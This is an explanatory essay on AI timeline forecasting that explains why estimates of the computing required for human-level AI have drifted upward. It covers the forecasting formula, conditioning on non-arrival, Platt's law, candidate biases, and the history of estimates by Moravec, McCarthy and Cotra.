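# Why estimated hardware requirements for human-level AI have drifted upward

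## How a hardware requirement becomes a predicted date

Many forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence, meaning a machine able to do the intellectual work that people do, begin with an estimate of how much computing such a machine would need. The forecaster then projects how available computing will grow from today's level and predicts human-level AI for the year in which it reaches that requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a recent forecast that grew out of this tradition, traces this method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, writing around 2000, both predicted the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a far more elaborate version, the Biological Anchors report (Bio Anchors),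 with a median date of about 2050.

Over the decades, many forecasters repeatedly raised their estimates of the hardware requirement. This upward drift did not always push back the predicted dates, because computers kept getting faster and cheaper. Since about 2022, several leading estimates of the requirement have fallen. How far a predicted date moves when the requirement changes depends on a few quantities that forecasters often don't emphasize.

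### Units

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computing, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures a rate. Older authors write "ops", or MIPS for millions of instructions per second. Grace (2015), for instance, uses Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS for the human brain, or 10^14 instructions per second. These numbers are rough, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and mostly ignore differences between kinds of operation.

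The computation needed to run a human-level system is measured as a rate, because the machine has to keep up with a person thinking, while the computation needed to train one is measured as the total number of operations it takes to adjust a model on data until it performs well. *Biological Anchors*, a long review of Cotra's report, gives her figures for both, about 10^16 FLOP/s to run the system and roughly 10^33 FLOP to train it. A machine working at 10^16 FLOP/s would need some three billion years to complete that training. For comparison, the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, is that of the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's figures are based on several compute anchors, which are known quantities, usually biological, that a forecaster uses to guess the requirement. The most common is the brain's own processing rate.

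Researchers keep learning to do more with each operation, which a count of raw operations doesn't capture. If a new method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the training compute, one machine using it does the work of ten using the old method. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gained since some reference year. The size of that gain is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly gain that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

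There may not be a single multiplier, because the gain from a better algorithm may depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the LSTM, an older type of language model, with the Transformer that replaced it. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These training runs are tiny by current standards, and applying the result at frontier scale means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. But if the pattern holds, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from growth in computing, and a slowdown in buying chips would slow effective compute both directly and by slowing these efficiency gains.

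### The true requirement and the estimated one

At any date there is some smallest amount of computing with which people could build human-level AI, given what they know by then. This true requirement can hardly rise. New knowledge adds methods to choose from and seldom takes one away, so the cheapest workable method gets cheaper or stays where it was. (The statement is about physical FLOP. In effective FLOP the forecaster holds the requirement at the algorithms of the reference year and counts later improvements as extra supply. Counting them on both sides would be an error, and moving the reference year forward lowers the stated requirement without anybody having changed their mind.)

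*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) makes this point the basis of its attack on the whole method. In Yudkowsky's account, AI arrives when the falling hardware requirement meets the rising amount of hardware available. He argues that forecasters can graph the available hardware but not the requirement, because they don't know how fast knowledge about building minds accumulates or how much computing each level of knowledge calls for. As an illustration, he supposes that in 1960 the quickest route to AI, for someone with an unlimited computer, might have been to simulate evolution using 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by small corrections, would since have reduced that by about ten orders of magnitude.

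These are guesses made for the sake of argument, but the direction is hard to dispute, and published estimates went the other way. In 1988, Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain. In 2020, Cotra also counted the computation needed for training and got a far larger total. The estimate rose because she included training, not because AI had become harder to build. Moravec was working before the era of huge training runs and had no particular reason to expect that training would need so much computation.

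*Biological Anchors* raises the natural objection that the next method might need more computing than the present one, just as deep learning needs more than anything Moravec had in mind. That is possible, and it would raise the estimate again. The increase would be right if the less demanding methods people had been counting on turned out never to work. Even then, the true requirement would not have risen, because those methods could not have produced human-level AI with any amount of computing. So the estimate can rise while the true requirement falls, and forecasters have only the estimate to work with.

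### The formula

Let *r* be the base-10 logarithm of the estimated requirement, *c* the base-10 logarithm of the computing available, and *g* the yearly growth of *c*. Supply then falls short by *r* − *c* orders of magnitude and makes up *g* of them each year. A forecast made in year *t* gives the arrival date

*A* = *t* + (*r* − *c*)/*g*.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, describes this last step as "simple division". It turns enormous disagreements about hardware into moderate disagreements about dates. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, recalls a workshop the year before at which a minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while another minority thought they might be ten short. If computing doubles every eighteen months, *g* is about 0.2, so three orders of magnitude take 15 years and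 ten take 50. A disagreement by a factor of ten million about hardware therefore becomes a 35-year disagreement about the date.

Now let the forecaster redo the calculation every year. A year passes, which adds one to *t*. Supply grows by *g*, which takes one year off the wait. If the requirement has not changed, these cancel and the date stays put. If the forecaster has meanwhile raised the requirement by *r′* orders of magnitude, the wait lengthens by *r′*/*g*. In symbols, with *g* constant,

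d*A*/d*t* = 1 + (*r′* − *g*)/*g* = *r′*/*g*.

The predicted date therefore moves later by *r′*/*g* years per year. It stays fixed when *r′* is zero and moves earlier when *r′* is negative. When *r′* is between zero and *g*, the date moves later by less than a year each year, so the predicted wait for human-level AI gets shorter even though the date gets later.

An invented example shows how easy this is to miss.

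| Forecast made in | Requirement (FLOP/s) | Available (FLOP/s) | *g* | Years away | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10^14 | 10^10 | 0.2 | 20 | 2020 |
| 2010 | 10^15 | 10^12 | 0.2 | 15 | 2025 |
| 2010, with *g* re-estimated | 10^15 | 10^12 | 0.3 | 10 | 2020 |

A forecast of "twenty years" made in 2000 points to 2020, and one of "fifteen years" made in 2010 points to 2025. The predicted date has slipped by five years, although the shorter wait makes AI sound five years closer. The formula gives the same slip, because the requirement rose by a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, which is half of *g* and moves the date half a year later each year.

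In the last row, the forecaster has also concluded that computing is growing faster than before. The requirement is ten times as large, but the predicted date is the same. Anyone who compares only the dates will think the forecast needed no revision for a decade.

Such a change can be made in good faith. Moravec (1998) had data supporting a very similar one, which showed that computing power had doubled every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every year by the time he wrote. This means *g* had risen from 0.15 to 0.2 to 0.3. Revising *g* changes the time needed to close the entire remaining gap, so it matters most when AI is far off. With six orders of magnitude to go, raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.3 brings the date ten years closer, enough to offset the ten years that a hundredfold increase in the requirement would add at the old rate.

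### Platt's law

If *r′* equals *g*, the requirement rises exactly as fast as the hardware, and AI always stays the same number of years away. This is the pattern described by Platt's law, under which forecasts put strong AI about thirty years after they are made.

Platt's law is named after the writer Charles Platt and comes from a parenthesis in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had just predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based on the hardware trend. He added that, as Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid the same vagueness, he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. A reprint of the essay marks Platt's remark as a private communication.

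Platt's observation, as Vinge reports it, is looser than the law. It is about how long people had been making such claims, and only implies how far ahead each claim looked. Yudkowsky turned it into a rule in 2021, when he noticed that Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. *Biological Anchors* points out that the rule is inexact even for famous cases, since Moravec in 1988 and Kurzweil in 2001 each looked 22 years ahead, and Vinge, who did say thirty, may have been joking. Moore's law is the regular doubling of what chips can do, and the essay's section title "What Moore's Law Giveth, Platt's Law Taketh Away" accurately describes *r′* = *g*. At *g* = 0.2, AI stays thirty years away only if the gap stays at six orders of magnitude, so the requirement must rise a hundredfold every decade.

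### Inputs that can offset one another

So far *c* and *g* have stood for computing in general, but in practice each combines several inputs. Kurzweil asked when a $1,000 computer would match the brain, while Moravec in 1988 asked when a supercomputer would, and that choice alone shifts the predicted date by years. Grace therefore lists the price of hardware, how fast it falls, and how much anyone is likely to pay, alongside the requirement itself.

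A model that Epoch AI released in 2023 has the same structure but adds gains from better algorithms. It multiplies spending on a training run by the FLOP each dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms. It predicts that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive in the year when this product exceeds the requirement. Its starting values were $61 million and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which multiply to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so *g* is the sum of the growth rates of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency.

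*g* is now far larger than the 0.2 or 0.3 used in older forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, chip performance per dollar grows by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, and training costs grow 3.5-fold, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. Together they account for the observed growth in training compute of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress adds another 1.0, bringing the total to 1.7. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the predicted date by seven months, compared with five years when *g* is 0.2. The simple formula with a constant *g* gives distant dates that are too early, because spending cannot grow this fast for decades without outgrowing the world economy. The 2023 model therefore caps the share of world output that can go into one training run.

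Errors in these inputs can move the predicted date more than many disagreements about the brain do. Cotra's model, and a 2023 extension of it by Tom Davidson, assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the measured figure was 10.7-fold, with most of the difference due to algorithms, which improved by 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%. At the measured rate, a fixed requirement that the models expected to be met in thirty years would be met in about sixteen. Other forecasters underestimated growth even more. When *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran Cotra's model with median answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament, the date moved from 2050 to around 2090, mainly because of different expectations about hardware prices and spending.

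When several inputs change together, their effects partly cancel. *Biological Anchors* tries this on Cotra's spreadsheet, cutting maximum spending from 1% of national output to 0.1%, slowing economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, speeding up algorithmic progress, and reweighting the anchors. These changes together move the median from 2052 to about 2065.

The remaining input is the target, the achievement whose date the forecaster is predicting. It has no symbol in the formula because it acts through *r*, but it can move a date further than any other input. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the achievement. The model's own first milestone, an AI that can take over all the coding at an AI company, is narrower than either definition. The model sets the requirement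 for this milestone by extrapolating the length of programming task that AI systems can complete. If a forecaster concludes that human-level AI needs a hundred times more computing than before, but in the same revision switches to a milestone that needs a hundred times less, *r* and the predicted date stay the same.

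## Why an estimate can rise with or without bias

A forecaster who reasons correctly will often keep raising the hardware requirement, so a rising estimate doesn't by itself show that the forecaster won't admit a mistake. If a forecaster is unsure how much computing human-level AI needs, and hardware passes some level without such AI appearing, the forecaster has to rule out that level. Only higher answers remain, so the estimate goes up.

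### Conditioning on non-arrival

Suppose a forecaster believes that human-level AI needs between 10^12 and 10^24 FLOP/s to run, and has no reason to favour any order of magnitude in that range over another. The forecaster's distribution is then uniform on a log scale, with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s. Hardware starts at 10^12 FLOP/s and grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, so it takes 30 years to close the gap of six orders of magnitude, and the forecaster predicts human-level AI in year 30.

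Twenty years later, hardware has reached 10^16 and AI has not arrived. That rules out exponents from 12 to 16, leaving a uniform distribution between 16 and 24 with a median of 20. Closing the remaining gap of four orders of magnitude takes another 20 years, so the forecaster now predicts year 40. This is ten years later than the original prediction, although nobody has learned anything new about brains or algorithms.

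| Year | Hardware (FLOP/s) | Chance of getting this far without AI | Median requirement (FLOP/s) | Years away | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^12 | 1 | 10^18 | 30 | year 30 |
| 20 | 10^16 | 2/3 | 10^20 | 20 | year 40 |
| 40 | 10^20 | 1/3 | 10^22 | 10 | year 50 |
| 50 | 10^22 | 1/6 | 10^23 | 5 | year 55 |

The median estimate of the hardware required grows half as fast as the hardware available, so each year the predicted date of human-level AI moves half a year later and the remaining wait gets half a year shorter.

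This arithmetic works only if somebody has used each level of computing it rules out in a serious attempt, which may happen years after the hardware goes on sale. Even then, a failure rules out that level only for the algorithms people tried. A better algorithm can make a previously insufficient level sufficient, so the forecaster has to state the requirement in effective compute. A forecaster who counts raw operations and rules out every level that hardware has passed will overestimate the requirement.

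### The balance of expected revisions

The forecaster can see in year 0 that the median will probably be 20 by year 20, so it may seem that they should say 20 at once. But the estimate rises to 20 only if AI fails to arrive. There is a one-third chance that AI arrives before hardware reaches 16, and in that case the requirement turns out to be 14 on average. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

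(1/3 × 14) + (2/3 × 20) = 18,

which is the estimate the forecaster started with. The rise to 20 is therefore not a bias.

This balance is a general property of probability. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the law of total probability. Thinking about what the data might show adds no information, so the average of the possible later beliefs must equal the present one. When the possible revisions differ in size, a rational person can still know which direction is more likely, although people often shorten the principle to the claim that they can't. As LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* puts it, a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

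Metodiev and colleagues work through an example in which a small rise is likely and a large fall is unlikely. In terms of a coin, someone starts with even odds between a fair coin and one of unknown bias, then sees five heads in a row. The probability that the coin is biased is now 0.84. A sixth head has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise that figure by 0.06, while a tail has a probability of about 0.20 and would lower it by 0.24. The observer will probably become a little more convinced that the coin is biased, but the expected change is zero.

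The hardware forecast is even more lopsided. In the first year, hardware moves from 12 to 12.2, and the chance that AI arrives is 1 in 60. The estimate drops by 5.9 orders of magnitude if AI arrives and rises by 0.1 if it doesn't. The forecaster will most likely make a long series of small upward revisions, and the chance of twenty in a row is two in three. A critic who treated each revision as a coin toss would put that chance at one in a million and conclude that something was badly wrong.

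Unbiased forecasters would lower their estimates a lot if human-level AI arrived early and raise them a little if it didn't, and these possible revisions would balance on average. Human-level AI did not arrive early, so the published record contains the small increases without the large decreases. We should therefore expect some upward drift even from unbiased forecasts.

The continued absence of human-level AI is a reason to raise the estimate, but the performance of weaker systems is also evidence. A forecaster should lower the estimate if those systems do better than expected for their level of computing, and raise it if they do worse. People may weigh these signals badly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) combined an experiment with data from betting and financial markets and found that people overreact to weak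 evidence and underreact to strong evidence. One more year without human-level AI is very weak evidence, so if AI forecasters behave like these subjects, they raise their estimates too much in quiet years and lower them too little after a breakthrough. That would produce excess upward drift, though the study did not test forecasts about AI.

### When Platt's law is rational

In the uniform example the wait shrinks because the top of the range, 10^24, gets closer. Under Platt's law the wait stays at thirty years, and a rational forecaster can produce that too, given a distribution with no top. Let the probability that the requirement lies more than *x* orders of magnitude above today's hardware be

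P(excess > *x*) = e^(−*x*/*m*),

where *m* is the average excess. This is an exponential tail. Now let hardware advance by *d* orders of magnitude without success. The probability that the requirement lies more than *x* orders above the new level is

e^(−(*x* + *d*)/*m*) / e^(−*d*/*m*) = e^(−*x*/*m*).

Because *d* cancels, the distribution over what is still needed is the same however much hardware has already proved insufficient. The median excess is therefore *m* ln 2, and the median wait is (*m* ln 2)/*g* years. If *g* is 0.2, a median wait of thirty years requires a median excess of six orders of magnitude, so *m* is about 8.7.

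A forecaster with this distribution gives AI a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. That implies a 50% chance of thirty years without AI and a 25% chance of sixty. So even sixty years of Platt's law would not be strong evidence that anybody was reasoning badly.

In raw operations, the same forecaster's median is always a million times the largest amount yet tried. If the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a power-law tail. A power law is also the distribution behind "Lindy's law", the observation that technologies that have lasted longer tend to have longer left. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a power law from the assumption that expected remaining life is proportional to age.

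The right rule depends on the shape of the distribution, and people seem able to tell shapes apart in everyday cases. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from partial information. Human life spans follow a bell curve, so the best guess hardly changes until a man nears the average age of death. Film earnings follow a power law, so the best guess is a fixed multiple of earnings so far, and a film that has taken $40 million should end at about $60 million. The terms of members of Congress have a distribution with an exponential tail, so the best guess is the time served so far plus a constant. The students' answers matched all three patterns. The paper's model assumes that the observer encounters the process at a random moment. AI forecasters have instead followed hardware from the beginning, but the exponential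 calculation above doesn't need that assumption.

The same students were also asked about the reigns of pharaohs, which again call for adding a constant, but the constant they added was too large. In a follow-up experiment with 35 undergraduates, the median guess for a typical reign was 30 years, which implied a time scale almost twice the true one. Someone who says "thirty years" every year could be making the same mistake, correctly adding a constant but choosing one that is too large.

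Some reasonable starting assumptions make predicted dates recede faster than Platt's law does. Epoch AI describes another forecast by Tom Davidson that sets aside the details of AI development and applies Laplace's rule of succession to the number of years without success. After *N* failed years, the basic rule gives a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of success in the next year and even odds of success within *N* + 1 years. The even-odds date is 31 years away after thirty failures and 61 years away after sixty, so it moves two years later for every year that passes.

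With skewed distributions like these, the balance described above holds for the mean but not for the median, which is the number forecasters usually publish. The exponential forecaster, for example, starts with a median excess of six orders of magnitude. Over the next twenty years hardware gains four orders, and there is a 63% chance that AI still hasn't arrived, in which case the median is ten orders above the starting level. Averaging over both outcomes, whether or not AI arrives, gives about seven. On average, the median rises by one order of magnitude without any bias, while the mean stays the same.

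An exponential tail can't continue forever. Cotra gives about 90% odds that the computing performed by all animal brains over evolution, roughly 10^41 FLOP, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. A forecaster who accepts some such ceiling must eventually shorten the wait, as in the uniform example, but that can take a long time. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report lists her probabilities as 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. If 2050 came with no AI and no other news, her new median would be the date when her original curve reaches 73.5%, halfway through the remaining 53%. A straight line between her two figures puts that date at 2093, though the real curve probably flattens over those decades, which would make it somewhat earlier. So in 2050, her updated distribution would again put AI several decades away.

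### An actual update

Few forecasters have shown how they adjust their estimates for the fact that the AI they are forecasting has not yet arrived. Cotra's Bio Anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), does so most explicitly (TAI is transformative AI). She started from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft and had the largest training run of 2019, at about 10^23 FLOP. If that much computing had been enough for transformative AI, she argued, some company would already have built it, or at least something of huge economic value. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to roughly zero.

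AlphaStar's training cost only about $1 million, and companies could have spent much more. Cotra assumed they would have if they had expected large profits, but she was less sure of this at higher prices. So she gradually reduced the update between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP and made none above that. This addresses the problem of untried levels by giving less weight to hardware that companies could have bought but didn't use than to hardware they did use.

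The update mostly reduced the probability of the low estimates. The Lifetime Anchor, which starts from the computing a brain does between birth and age 32, lost about 30% of its probability. A neural-network anchor for tasks with quick feedback lost about 10%, and each of the others lost less than 5%. Cotra then gave the Lifetime Anchor a weight of 5%. She described the evidence from non-arrival as almost a twofold update against it, though a 30% loss supports a factor of only about 1.4. She also had other reasons to discount it, such as how many more examples a model needs than a person does.

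These changes are small next to the whole forecast, because most of Cotra's probability already lay far above anything companies had tried. The fact that human-level AI hasn't arrived can't explain the jump from Moravec's estimate to Cotra's, and it doesn't determine whether the forecast date moves earlier or later. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the quick-feedback anchor as ruled out, since AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds and are making progress on those that take hours. Ruling it out should raise the requirement, but rerunning Davidson's version of the model with the faster growth that Epoch AI measured gives a date of 2030.

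### Other explanations

An estimate can rise because the forecaster left something out. People who list what a mind needs are more likely to miss an item than to count one twice, so later corrections tend to be additions. Cotra's Lifetime Anchor is an example. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds does 10^24 FLOP, and an early version of her model used that figure unadjusted. The figure leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, such as a readiness to recognise faces or learn grammar, and how inefficiently machines learn. The language model GPT-3 needed about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar needed ten thousand lifetimes of play. Cotra settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median a thousand times higher than 10^24 FLOP.

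If estimates rise because earlier ones left out components, they should jump whenever somebody names a missing component, and the jumps should get smaller as fewer components remain missing. More detailed estimates should also start higher and move less. Everyday tasks offer some support for this. According to a Colby College page on time prediction, people may underestimate less when they split a job such as "homework" into its parts.

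A forecaster may instead carefully measure the wrong quantity. The brain's processing rate is a sensible guide to the computation needed to run a mind but a poor guide to the computation needed to produce one. Cotra compares running a mind to the energy an object uses, and producing one to the energy needed to manufacture the object. In the comparisons she relies on, human technology is typically ten to a thousand times worse than nature in energy use and a thousand to a hundred thousand times worse in manufacturing energy. Her biological starting points run from 10^24 FLOP for one lifetime to 10^41 for evolution, a gap that would take 85 years to cover at the old hardware growth rate, so the choice of quantity matters more than precision in measuring it. If forecasters make this kind of error, estimates should jump once, by a large amount, when they switch quantities. Estimates of the old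 quantity, such as the brain's processing rate, should stay roughly where they were.

Forecasters may also anchor on a comfortable horizon. Thirty years is near enough to justify attention and far enough away that they won't soon look foolish. A model with many uncertain inputs leaves them room to arrive at that figure, which is part of Yudkowsky's case against Bio Anchors. Cotra's main source on algorithms found that the computing needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months. She slowed this to every two to three years for transformative AI, while acknowledging "massive room for judgment". Her reason was that narrow tasks with clear scores are easier to optimise. Even the unadjusted rate, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year, would have been far below the 200% that Epoch AI later measured.

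If people were anchoring on a wait of thirty years, their forecasts should stay near that figure whatever method they used, and a change to one input should bring an offsetting change to another. Cotra's later forecast doesn't fit this pattern, because by 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, cutting the wait from thirty years to eighteen. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, also published more than one horizon. In the discussion thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some inside knowledge recalls that only Bio Anchors had a median of about thirty years, while one of Open Philanthropy's other reports came out significantly longer and another significantly shorter.

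The planning fallacy is the best-studied of the psychological explanations. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term in 1979 for people's tendency to be confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. In their account, people picture the steps of the task and neglect how long comparable tasks took. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students close to finishing a thesis when they would submit it. The average prediction was 33.9 days. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average, and fewer than half of the group finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Students who expected to take longer did take longer, so the predictions were still informative.

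In further studies, Buehler and colleagues found that people blamed earlier delays on outside, temporary causes, which let them go on believing their next plan. The bias disappeared when the experimenters had people relate their past experience to the prediction. It reversed in observers, who overestimated how long other people would take. If the same bias affects AI forecasts, people building AI should name earlier dates than outsiders, and forecasts should slip less when forecasters keep a record of past misses. This explanation fits the roboticist Moravec better than Cotra, who was forecasting other people's work. Because it concerns time, it also explains late dates more readily than a rising count of operations.

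Incentives could also lead people to give low estimates deliberately. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large public works may understate cost and time to win approval. The Sydney Opera House was expected to cost $7 million and open in 1963, but a reduced version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. An AI researcher seeking funds has the same reason to give a low hardware requirement and raise it later. But incentives can explain almost any estimate unless the critic says beforehand which way they should push it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes some critics who accuse AI forecasters of choosing dates too late for anyone to check, and others who accuse them of choosing early dates because they want to live forever. Testing the incentive explanation requires comparing estimates from people with different stakes, or from the same person before and after their stakes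 changed.

Finally, the average published estimate can rise even if no forecaster changes their mind. Suppose twelve people each publish one estimate of the log requirement, at 12.5, 13.5 and so on up to 23.5, for an average of 18. When hardware reaches 16 without AI, the lowest four are proved wrong, and the remaining eight average 20. The numbers are the same as for the single forecaster who conditioned on non-arrival, but here the rise comes entirely from selection.

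The surviving average can also be too high. If the true value is 18, then by the time hardware reaches 17 the seven surviving estimates average 20.5, because hardware progress has ruled out the lowest estimates but none of the high ones. A refuted estimate is wrong, but it is still evidence of how widely such guesses scatter and where they centre. A survey that includes only the surviving estimates loses that information.

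Several of these causes can operate at once, and a single rise in the estimated requirement is consistent with most of them. A reader who has successive dated versions of a forecast can look for the following differences.

| Explanation | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on non-arrival | Small rises as attempts at each level fail, of the size the forecaster's earlier distribution implies | Rises before anyone has tried the levels in question, or much larger than that distribution implies |
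| Overreaction to weak evidence | Rises too large in quiet years, and falls too small after breakthroughs | Large, prompt cuts after a breakthrough |
| Omitted components | Jumps that each come with a newly named component, and that shrink over time | Rises with nothing added to the list |
| Wrong quantity | One large jump when forecasters switch quantities, with estimates of the old quantity unchanged | A gradual rise within a single quantity |
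| Comfortable horizon | The same wait from different methods, and offsetting changes to other inputs | A wait that changes freely when the forecaster corrects an input |
| Planning fallacy | Earlier dates from builders than from outsiders, and less slippage among people who use their past misses | Equal slippage among people with no part in the work |
| Incentives | Estimates that differ with the forecaster's stake and change when the stake does | Matching estimates from people with opposite stakes |
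| Selection | A rising average among unrefuted estimates, while each person's own estimate stays put | The same people raising their own estimates |

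## Estimates of the computing needed to run a human-level mind

In the early 1970s most AI researchers thought they already had enough computing power. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, believed that existing computers could support human-level intelligence and that only theory was missing. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy, his adviser, jokingly put the shortfall at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Computers at the time ran at about 1 MIPS, so McCarthy's view implied a requirement of 10^6 operations per second or less.

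Moravec disagreed because he worked on vision. He explains in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) that early computers did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, which made them look powerful only because people are so bad at arithmetic. By the 1970s, programs could also draw inferences and play games at a modest human level, so people working on these problems had little reason to feel short of computing power. But on a 1 MIPS machine, a single image filled the memory and a serious analysis of it took hours, while human vision does far more than that many times a second.

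In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec claimed that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, and that this gap was holding the field back. McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that he doubted the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the power. He thought the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence with good enough programs, but conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

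McCarthy also had a good argument that speed wasn't the only obstacle. If it were, a slow computer would still get the right answer, only late. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do all the visual processing for one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy thought it should be possible to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision. A partial answer in Moravec's paper is that faster machines let researchers compare competing schemes by experiment, whereas waiting two days for each result limits how many they can try.

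McCarthy never raised his estimate. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, its programmers don't understand the task well enough. Someone who reasons this way blames every failure on missing ideas, so they have no reason to raise their estimate when computers reach the estimated speed without achieving human-level AI. McCarthy could have been right, since nobody has shown that 10^6 operations per second is too little for every possible program.

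### Moravec's estimates

In 1974, Moravec wrote up his first estimate, about 10^12 operations per second, which he got by counting switching operations in the brain and comparing them with switching in computer circuits. In a version of the calculation in his 1976 paper, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change state once a millisecond, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. By the same measure, a PDP-10 could process at most 10^7 bits per second. Moravec rounded the ratio of about four million down to one million, and a million machines at 1 MIPS perform 10^12 operations per second.

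In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children* (1988), he switched to a different method. He looked for a piece of the nervous system whose job computers could already do, worked out how much computing that job took, and scaled up. The piece he chose was the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, sets out the steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there.
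2. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, so it makes 10^7 detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by 10^5 gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

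In the 1980s, the first three steps gave the same 10^9, but Moravec scaled it up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this change accounts for the whole tenfold increase to 10^14. His 1998 text gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the brain at 10^12. The estimate therefore varies a hundredfold depending on which ratio is used to scale from retina to brain. In 2000, Moravec called this step a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

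Moravec offered two checks on his estimate that a human brain is equivalent to a computer running at about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). The first uses memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, the same ratio that computer buyers have kept to for decades. The second check, in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, uses Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The chess comparison is weak support because one part in three hundred would have sounded just as plausible if the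 estimate had been ten times higher.

Moravec's estimate thus rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998 because he changed his method. The failure of AI to arrive can't explain the increase, because nobody had tried any of the levels he abandoned. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 and had reached only a few hundred MIPS by 1997, still more than three orders of magnitude below his lowest estimate. The reason he gave for his last change of method had nothing to do with dates.

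### How the date stayed near 2030

Each time Moravec revised the requirement, he also revised his assumption about who would pay for the machine.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, as recalled in 2004 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| 1976 paper | 10^12 | $1 million of processors | about 1986 |
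| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories make | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | the 2020s, or about 2030 |

(The 2010 date associated with the 1988 book was for a supercomputer, and the 2040 date of 1999 was for a finished humanlike robot.)

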